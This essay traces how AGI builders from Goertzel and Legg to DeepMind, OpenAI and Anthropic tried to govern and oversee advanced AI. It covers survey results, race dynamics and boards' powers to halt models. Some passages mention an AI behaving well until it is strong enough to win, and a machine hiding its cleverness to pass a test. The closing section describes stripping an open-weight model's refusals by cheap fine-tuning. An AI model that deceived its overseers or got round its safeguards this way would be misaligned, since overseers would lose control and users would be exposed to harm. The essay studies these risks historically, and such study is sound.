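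To choose the AI's goals, Goertzel and Pitt proposed "coherent blended volition", a revision of Yudkowsky's idea. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to predict what people would agree on if they were wiser, whereas Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to reach agreement themselves, by exploring possible futures in detail with opponents until everyone felt that the result kept enough of what mattered to them. They took the method from talks that had helped to end apartheid in South Africa. They hoped that new Internet tools could extend it to the whole world, though they noticed that existing sites tended to group like-minded people and encouraged very short messages. The method gives living people more say than Yudkowsky's did, but one stubborn group could hold up an agreement indefinitely, and Goertzel and Pitt set no rule for ending the discussion.

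OpenCog was far from this. Its characters in virtual worlds had goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that the team hadn't chosen these goals to make the system friendly.

A fork could undo most of the safeguards. A programmer who found that consulting people slowed the AI down could delete its goal of consulting them. Goertzel and Pitt saw this problem most clearly when they discussed the "Nanny", Goertzel's new name for his Singularity Steward. They imagined one team using OpenCog to build the Nanny while another used a fork of it to launch a self-improving AI as fast as possible. The Nanny team, which wanted everyone to wait, would then have to finish first.

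Their last proposal was to build AGI sooner rather than later. They reasoned that progress would be slow while computers were slow, giving researchers time to develop their ethics alongside the software. If they waited, some less scrupulous group might rush ahead with much faster machines. But if OpenCog had worked, its code would have been public, and the less scrupulous group could have downloaded a tested design and run it on those faster machines. OpenCog never produced such a design. Its present code page lists the logic engine, the attention system and the original program-evolving component among its "fossils", experiments that were "educational and fun, but turned out to be unworkable".

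## 2009 to 2010: one careful project or many competing teams

Goertzel and Pitt imagined two teams racing each other with the same public code. Funders of AGI research also have to decide how many teams there should be, and the builders disagreed about this in 2009 and 2010. The Singularity Institute favoured one careful design. Legg wanted a funder to back several at once, and Goertzel wanted $25 million for his own.

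### What 21 people at a conference expected

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people who attended AGI-09, the AGI conference of March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent AI groups. All but four were doing AI research. The respondents gave a best guess and a range of dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for a human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans.

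The median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014). Respondents agreed that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the rest. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide how clever it was.

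They also had to estimate the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company seeking profit. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine summary by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), reported that opinions "diverged wildly". Four people put the chance above 60% whoever the builder was. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The others thought the builder mattered but disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some feared the machine itself, and others the people who would control it.

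The 21 weren't a random sample of AGI researchers, since people who attend an AGI conference are likely to expect AGI soon. Even in a random sample of that size, four such answers would be compatible with anything from about 5% to 42% of the field holding that view. In 2012–13 another group from AGI conferences gave very similar dates for human-level AI (2022, 2040 and 2065), according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, but this mostly shows that the community's opinion was stable. No one at AGI-09 could know from experience which kind of builder was safest. The answers do show that some builders outside the Institute took the danger seriously and that they disagreed about who should go first.

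Baum and his co-authors also asked respondents to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year (or $1 billion, on some forms with a typing error). This moved their predicted dates by only a few years. Several preferred modest sums for many groups to a crash programme with one approach, and some pointed to the failure of well-funded efforts such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were probably sincere, because the respondents would have gained most from a large increase in funding. This is a good reason to believe their doubts about the $100 billion, but a weaker reason to trust their preference for small grants, which would have gone to groups like theirs.

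### Legg's parent organisation

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind a year later, made his own case for spreading the money in an August 2009 blog post, *Funding safe AGI*. He wrote that, from outside, the Institute seemed to think AGI was so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system had any hope of being safe. He compared this to betting on a single, heavily constrained horse, and expected it to fail.

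He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop any that made no progress and replace them with teams that had new ideas. General work on safety would continue in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible.

Funding more teams raises the chance that at least one succeeds. In a made-up example, if each design had a 5% chance of working and the designs failed independently, funding ten teams instead of one would raise that chance from 5% to about 40%. Safety researchers would also have a real design to study. But there would be about a 9% chance that two or more of the ten teams succeeded, and the parent would then have to restrain them all.

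Legg's timing had some support. In a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Holden Karnofsky suggested that people would develop better tools for thinking about AGI before anyone built one, and that these tools might make the Institute's early safety work moot. Yudkowsky opposed leaving safety work until late. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. The results might not fit the project's design. For example, a team that had never worked out where its system's goals were stored might have to start again just when it was closest to success.

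### The Halloween scenario

On 31 October 2009 Legg spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of his 43 slides, which set out what he feared. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (a kind of layered neural network) and understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

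He had some evidence for the last two assumptions. A general learning program called MC-AIXI could already learn noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man without starting from expert strategies. Neuroscientists could switch parts of the reward system on and off in genetically modified mice, and the ones he asked expected to understand the system well before 2020.

If all this happened, many groups would work on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. A program that scaled perfectly could then do in a day what would take nearly three years on a desktop. Legg expected there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. Wood saw no easy solution. He thought it would be hard to move researchers into Friendly AI, because they worked independently in many countries, and reckless simply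 to hope that AGI would take longer.

The scenario fits poorly with Legg's own plan, in which safety becomes the priority when a team makes serious progress. In the scenario, the same promising results would also get the team a far more powerful machine, so it might have very little time for safety work. Many of the groups would also have no connection with his parent organisation.

### Thirty-three people and an artificial toddler

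In October 2010 Goertzel worked out the smallest team that could make fairly fast progress on his design. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five people for the underlying software, five for robotics, five for virtual worlds, and five more for testing, documentation and administration. With himself, Pennachin and a business manager, that made 33. At an average of $130,000 each they would cost $4.3 million a year, or $5 million with hardware and an office. He thought they could build an "AGI toddler" in about five years for $25 million, or as little as $10 million outside the United States.

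He estimated that his colleagues had already implemented about 40% of the design, mostly choosing the parts that Novamente's customers needed. Several people rich enough to fund the rest respected the project but weren't confident it would work. He therefore hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to attract funding for OpenCog and many other AGI projects.

Many commenters were glad he didn't have the money. One multiplied a 0.1% chance of extinction by six billion people, got six million expected deaths, and compared going ahead to committing the Holocaust. Pitt answered that about 50 million people die every year, so an AGI that prevented even half of those deaths would outweigh the risk.

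Neither of them compared building AGI now with building it later. By Pitt's figures, a year's delay loses 25 million lives, about the same as the expected deaths from a 0.42% chance of killing six billion people. A year spent on safety is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.42 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept a longer delay.

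### The Scary Idea, premise by premise

Goertzel replied more fully on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*. He defined the "Scary Idea" as the Institute's claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four premises he had often heard.

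One premise was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. Goertzel found this plausible, though he thought that great intelligence might bring a feeling of connection with other beings. He also told his commenters that the premise hardly mattered, because builders don't pick minds at random but start from human ideas and try to make something good. But if builders don't know how to specify what they want, their good intentions may rule out fewer minds than they expect.

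In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader argued that a clever AGI would gain more from long-term cooperation with people than from destroying them. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the principle by which a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to employ him and spend her own time on law. The reply was that this principle only shows that trading with someone is better than ignoring them, whereas an AGI that could easily turn people into something more useful would weigh trade against doing that.

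Goertzel returned to the link between intelligence and good goals in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. He said that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse seemed to him a stupid goal. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, answered that it was stupid only by the standards of somebody with other goals. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals, whatever they were, so his own definition gave him no reason to expect an intelligent machine to be kind.

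The Institute's supporters also held that human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for people. Yudkowsky had written that losing a single dimension of value could make the whole future worthless. Goertzel thought values were robust, because they had changed throughout history and took many forms. If part of a value system disappeared, he expected the rest to grow something related, but not necessarily identical, in its place. He was right that the post his commenters cited mostly referred to arguments elsewhere. But his evidence came from humans, who all have similar brains, and his critics feared exactly the kind of related but not identical values he expected.

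The premise about hard takeoff mattered most for Goertzel's plans. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely before a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He called the idea of a toddler-level AGI suddenly becoming superhuman "fantastically unlikely". Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard that a machine might behave well until it was strong enough to win, and a commenter pointed out that this could happen even in a soft takeoff.

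In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, the economist Robin Hanson also doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month, and doubted even more that a small, secretive team would design the safeguard that stopped it. He still expected competition to produce machines whose values people would dislike. He thought trying to prevent this soon, through something like a world government, would be more dangerous than accepting it.

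The last premise was that a hard takeoff would probably be fatal unless it began from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel said he had no strong sense of the odds, which he thought would depend on features of AGIs that researchers could discover only through experiments. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. Physicists might revise the laws the proof relied on, nobody could define "safety" precisely enough to prove it, and he suspected that any intelligent system with limited computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

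A defender of the Institute objected that Friendly AI aimed to avoid designs that risked corrupting their goals each time they rewrote themselves, and had never meant perfect safety. Goertzel had predicted a similar drift in 2002. The defender's standard is reasonable and more modest than the proof Goertzel attacked, but it gave him no method he could apply to OpenCog.

### Who decides when to slow down

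Goertzel's plan had changed little since 2004. Researchers would study early AGIs, and humanity would then "collectively" decide whether to go on, pause or build an AGI Nanny. He still didn't explain how humanity would make that decision. In Legg's plan the parent organisation would decide, but it would need to recognise serious progress. Respondents at AGI-09 disagreed about whether a machine would do Nobel-quality science before or after it could pass as human in conversation, so no particular achievement was an obvious signal to stop.

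The parent would also be judging its own investment. It would drop teams that made no progress, and a team that spent six months testing its system might seem to be making none.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained that rivals would find it hard to slow down because everybody shares the risk of an accident, while most of the benefit goes to whoever finishes first. They were writing mainly about states, but the reasoning applies to companies too. They expected those most optimistic or careless about the risk to take the lead. A treaty would require very intrusive inspections, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers.

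Suppose two equally good teams each value their own safe success at 100, the other's safe success at 20 and a disaster at zero. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2%, which gives each an expected value of 58.8. If only one cuts corners, it is certain to finish first but the risk of disaster is 10%, so its expected value is 90 and the careful team's is 18. If both cut corners, each again has an even chance of winning, the risk is 10% and the expected value for each is 54. Each team therefore does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

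A parent that valued success by either team at 100 could expect 98 if both were careful and 90 if either cut corners, so it would want both to be careful. This gives Legg's plan an advantage over ten unrelated companies, provided that the parent can make its teams obey and their researchers can't take the work to another investor.

It has no such control over outsiders. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later modelled a race in which extra teams and greater hostility between them could increase the danger, especially when taking risks mattered more than skill. Information about the race could also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks.

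New money can also attract new teams. After two investment funds put $15 million into an AGI company called Vicarious, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* imagined the deal leading to another $450 million of similar projects over ten years. Goertzel hoped his AGI Sputnik would set off new projects in much the same way. If one of Legg's teams produced such a demonstration, the parent would be trying to slow that team down while other investors paid its rivals to catch up.

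## 2010 to 2026: owners, boards and staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Legg never set up the parent organisation he had proposed in 2009. In 2010 he started one of the teams himself, founding DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. They soon had to work out how to take money from others without letting them decide what happens to an AGI, a problem Yudkowsky had tried to plan around in 2000. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same problem with far larger sums.

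### DeepMind sells, with conditions

DeepMind had direct links to the earlier projects. Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, and he and Hassabis met Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Institute, to which Thiel donated. *Ego, Fear and Money*, a New York Times history by Cade Metz and colleagues (2023), reports that Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel, whose fund then invested about $2.25 million. So the Institute helped DeepMind get started, but this doesn't show that DeepMind's founders took their ideas about control from it.

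Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Metz and colleagues put the price at $650 million. The founders' conditions were that Google could not use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Hal Hodson (2019) reported in *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the Economist's magazine *1843*, that a signed agreement gave this board legal control of DeepMind's core AGI technology.

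DeepMind's founders accepted Google as a commercial owner but tried to keep any future AGI out of its control. Of the earlier builders, Voss came closest to this arrangement. He too wanted a private company to build AGI, but he trusted its commercial purpose to make the machine benign. DeepMind's arrangement required someone to recognise an AGI when it arrived, a difficulty that Legg's funding plan had shared. Until then, Google owned the code and the computers and paid the staff.

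The board never gained real authority. Google didn't disclose who was on it. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted a meeting of the board at SpaceX in August 2015, and that December he helped launch OpenAI, a competing laboratory. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control such a powerful technology. In 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the talks, and that a group made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

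DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. In 2019 Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, more than Yudkowsky's largest budget for an entire seed AI project. The founders could resign, but they couldn't take the code with them, and few others could have supplied the computers. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of both. In 2025 Google dropped its 2018 public promise not to build AI for weapons, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. That promise was separate from the terms of DeepMind's sale, which Google has never published, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those terms still apply.

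### OpenAI and the donor who wanted control

Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they feared Google's hold on DeepMind. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if AGI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", in an email later made public through Musk's lawsuit. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start openai". The tweet is better evidence of Yudkowsky's influence than any similarity between their plans, although Altman wrote it seven years after the founding and may have been teasing a critic.

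OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, the same as Yudkowsky's top budget. It came closer than any other later project to his plan of January 2000, because it was a charity funded by rich donors, had no investors and meant to share its research. Yudkowsky had wanted a donor wealthy enough that the project could stop worrying about money. Musk was that wealthy, and he put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). However, the other founders became concerned about Musk himself.

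*OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) gives the company's side of the dispute. According to OpenAI, when the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted majority ownership, control of the first board and the post of chief executive. It wrote that he withheld his funding during the talks and that another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered the salaries. Musk was then in the position of Alice, the donor in Yudkowsky's example of the donor, the planner and the programmer, if she had stopped paying and asked for Bob's job. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told Musk in an email that the proposed structure would let him become a dictator if he chose to. Musk left in 2018.

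In the Charter it published that April, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It promised to stop competing with any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This promise addresses the race that Shulman and Armstrong had described, because a company that values a rival's safe success as highly as its own has no reason to cut corners. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival deserved help, and its employees and investors would lose money if it decided to help one.

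By then OpenAI's founders knew that donations would not be enough. In December 2018 Musk wrote to them that competing with Google "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". Three months later OpenAI created a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

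Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. Yudkowsky had wrongly doubted that any investor would accept founders who weren't trying to make a profit. He had also warned that a project without its own hardware would need a major funder, who would then hold a veto. OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft later acquired broad rights to use OpenAI's technology.

### A board acts and the staff threaten to leave

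On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

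Yudkowsky had wanted engineers to be able to defeat a board in this way, and had relied on open code to make their threat credible. OpenAI's code was closed, but Microsoft's rights to it made the staff's threat credible. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that his company had the people, computing power, data and rights to continue if OpenAI disappeared. Microsoft could have blocked the staff's plan by refusing to take part, but it chose to back them.

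Sutskever, who understood OpenAI's systems as well as anyone, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman, so the dismissal did not fit Yudkowsky's nightmare scenario, in which timid donors overrule engineers who understand the machine. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and had considered removing him for at least a year. Three days after the dismissal, he signed the staff's letter demanding Altman's return. Yudkowsky had wanted the person who knew most about the AI to make the decisions, but at OpenAI that person might have decided differently from one day to the next.

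No one has shown that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous machine. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown in trust is hard to separate from concerns about safety, since directors can't judge safety without accurate information.

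Still, the directors explained almost nothing to the staff. According to the employees' letter, the directors told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". An employee who knew only this had good reason to side with Altman. Many employees also had a financial reason, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

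The episode is therefore stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's safeguard than for it. If the directors had found a real danger and tried to halt a training run, the same 700 people could have gone to Microsoft and resumed the work there without answering the directors' argument. The threat of a mass departure works as well against a good board as against a bad one, and it still doesn't help employees who want everyone to stop.

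That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the merger and that the talks soon failed, partly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This was probably the closest OpenAI came to keeping the Charter's promise to join a rival, though the directors were looking for new management and nobody had announced that AGI was close.

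### The foundation and the lawsuit

OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can also appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

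These powers are stronger on paper than those of the 2023 board, which had no such agreement with a public official behind it. But many of the same people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He attends the company's board meetings without a vote. For ordinary releases, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

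Musk tried to enforce the original mission through the courts. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of breach of charitable trust, meaning they had taken money for one purpose and used it for another. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected his claims after two hours. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jurors found he had missed a three-year deadline and did not rule on the merits. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

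The courts have therefore not settled whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. As a donor, Musk could withhold money and later sue, but neither gave him control. The attorney general obtained binding terms because the state supervises charities. Hibbard argued in 2003 that only elected governments could make powerful builders answer to the public. This part of OpenAI's history supports his argument, although the state was applying charity law, not a law about AI.

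### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". Yudkowsky had wanted his engineers to be able to leave together, too. But Amodei's group couldn't take OpenAI's code, and OpenAI could still use it after they left, so their departure added another company to the race.

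Anthropic's founders raised $124 million in their first funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Tallinn had also given money to the Institute and invested in DeepMind. His investment in Anthropic, like the introduction to Thiel, is a documented case of a funder linking the old mailing-list community to a modern laboratory.

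Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to oversee the people in charge. The trust is a separate body, which the plans of 2004 had lacked, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it divided money and votes among five kinds of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, describes them.

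| Shares | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None on general matters | Yes |
| Class F | A company formed by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

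The general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The founders can fill those three seats even if every other shareholder votes against them. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast their joint vote, as Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out. Ordinary shareholders would decide the three seats only if the founders couldn't reach a majority, because the founders' votes would then generally follow theirs.

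Ownership has little to do with this. Amodei reportedly owns only about 2% of Anthropic. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, but neither has a general vote, so Google, which also owns DeepMind, is one of the largest shareholders in a rival it can't direct. Yudkowsky had refused investors because he expected them to interfere. Anthropic took investors' money without giving them a general vote. Yudkowsky had not considered that option in 2000, probably because no investor would have offered him such terms.

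The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. Zinner notes that one of its four seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees may be unable to fill most of the board by themselves. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one of the trust's seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken a tie between the two groups.

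The trustees also choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker. Letting trustees choose their successors protects the trust from shareholders, but outsiders can't easily replace trustees who do nothing.

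Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body that helps it balance profit with its public purpose. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Anthropic must give it advance notice of some decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust could then try to stop them through the directors it has chosen. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board has the last word on releasing a dangerous model. The trustees therefore can't order a halt and would have to persuade directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace them with directors who would.

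Even then, the trustees might lose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If he is right, Anthropic has turned something like the events at OpenAI in 2023 into a formal procedure, in which employees can help their leaders defeat the disinterested overseers by voting instead of threatening to leave. A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation and may protect the company from foolish trustees, but employees who own shares have a lot to lose from a decision to stop.

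In its filing, Anthropic called the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Goertzel also used the word "steward", but his Singularity Steward was a machine that would hold back dangerous technology, and there is no sign that Anthropic had it in mind. The founders' half of the structure is much closer to Yudkowsky's answer in 2000, which left the decision to the builders. The trust was meant to add an outside check, which his answer lacked.

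### What it costs to leave

Yudkowsky's largest budget in 2000 was roughly $1 billion. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) lists $417 billion in future leases alone.

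These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Yudkowsky was estimating the cost of one project, while Anthropic has promised to buy computing over many years, much of it to serve customers. Inflation has also roughly halved the value of a dollar since 2000. A shorter period gives a fairer comparison. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about $194 million a day, so Yudkowsky's top budget would cover about five days.

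Employees who leave Anthropic can't lawfully take its trained models with them, whereas Yudkowsky's engineers could have taken the public code. Even a hundredth of Anthropic's computing would cost a departing group about $700 million for a year. Few organisations have that much spare hardware, and most of those few are Anthropic's competitors or suppliers.

Raising money has become easier, at least for famous researchers. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which said its only product would be a safe superintelligence. Within months it had raised $1 billion, with about ten employees. That sum was at the top of Yudkowsky's range and would have paid for his entire plan, but for Safe Superintelligence it was only starting money. The company closely resembles the small private team Yudkowsky wanted after September 2000, though nobody has shown that Sutskever modelled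 it on the Institute.

High costs also give suppliers power that doesn't depend on votes. When Anthropic went public, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD, bought $26 billion of its nonvoting stock in a private sale. Five of the seven already supplied it with chips or computing capacity. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that this doesn't show any supplier has used such rights to pressure the company. But if a trust wanted to slow Anthropic down, the company would still have to pay for its computing, much of which it has ordered years in advance.

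### Leaving alone

Yudkowsky wanted contracts that let staff resign together without penalty. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI, by contrast, made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

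The best-known departures of autumn 2026 were also by individuals. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

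Neither man could take a model with him or bring a company to a halt. OpenAI can replace one person, but it could not have continued without the roughly nine in ten employees who threatened to leave at once in 2023. Still, outsiders take a warning more seriously from someone who has given up a well-paid job to make it. Public attention to the risk of extinction rose sharply after Coxon left.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged the employees most worried about the technology to leave as well. A large coordinated departure might slow a laboratory down, but a gradual one could make it less cautious. If 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would refuse to take part in a reckless training run and 15 of them resign, only 5 of the remaining 85 would refuse, and the laboratory could hire 15 people who would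 take part.

Some worried researchers have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. As an employee, he can argue with colleagues and see evidence that outsiders can't. But if he loses the argument, he can only accept the decision or resign, and if he resigned he would have to leave the code behind, unlike Yudkowsky's engineers.

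## 2015 to 2026: published models, outside authority and decisions left to the machine

Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 relied on public code, and OpenAI's founders made a similar promise when they opened the laboratory in December 2015. They said they would encourage their researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Within a month, their chief scientist explained in private why they would later have to be less open.

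### An email about openness

On 2 January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article on hard takeoff. He summarised its argument that, if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange to answer his lawsuit.

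Billy Brown had raised much the same worry on the Extropians list in 1999. But in the fuller quotation given by VentureBeat, Sutskever also called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Researchers who joined because they believed in open science had no way of knowing that the founders already expected to give it up.

In his complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. The email weakens his charge of betrayal, since he had agreed to the principle, but it doesn't show that safety determined when the secrecy began. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Either reason could explain the secrecy, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

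### Why weights are different from source code

Yudkowsky and Goertzel expected programmers to write the workings of a mind in source code that other programmers could read. Today's developers instead write a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model answers well. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. An open-weight release consists of the weights and a short program for running the model, usually without the training data.

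People who could never have made a model can still use it, because running a model takes far less computation than training it. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a total of 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token it produces. A machine at the limit in Hibbard's draft law, 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would need about 190 years to train this model, but in principle it could run the trained model at 5,000 tokens a second.

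Goertzel and Pitt had hoped that many readers would find OpenCog's faults. Reading this model's weights at one per second would take about 3,000 years, and no comments explain what any of them are for. Outsiders can still test a model and study its inner workings, and they can do so more freely with their own copy than through a company's website. The company can't secretly alter that copy or take it away. But outsiders can't repair a fault by rewriting a line, as a volunteer could with Aicore. They have to train the model further and hope nothing else changes.

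Further training also makes safeguards easier to remove. A programmer who wanted to delete OpenCog's goal of consulting people would first have had to find it, but someone with a model's weights can remove a safeguard without finding it, by training the model for a few hours on suitable examples. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 doing this to one of Meta's open-weight models, which then mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

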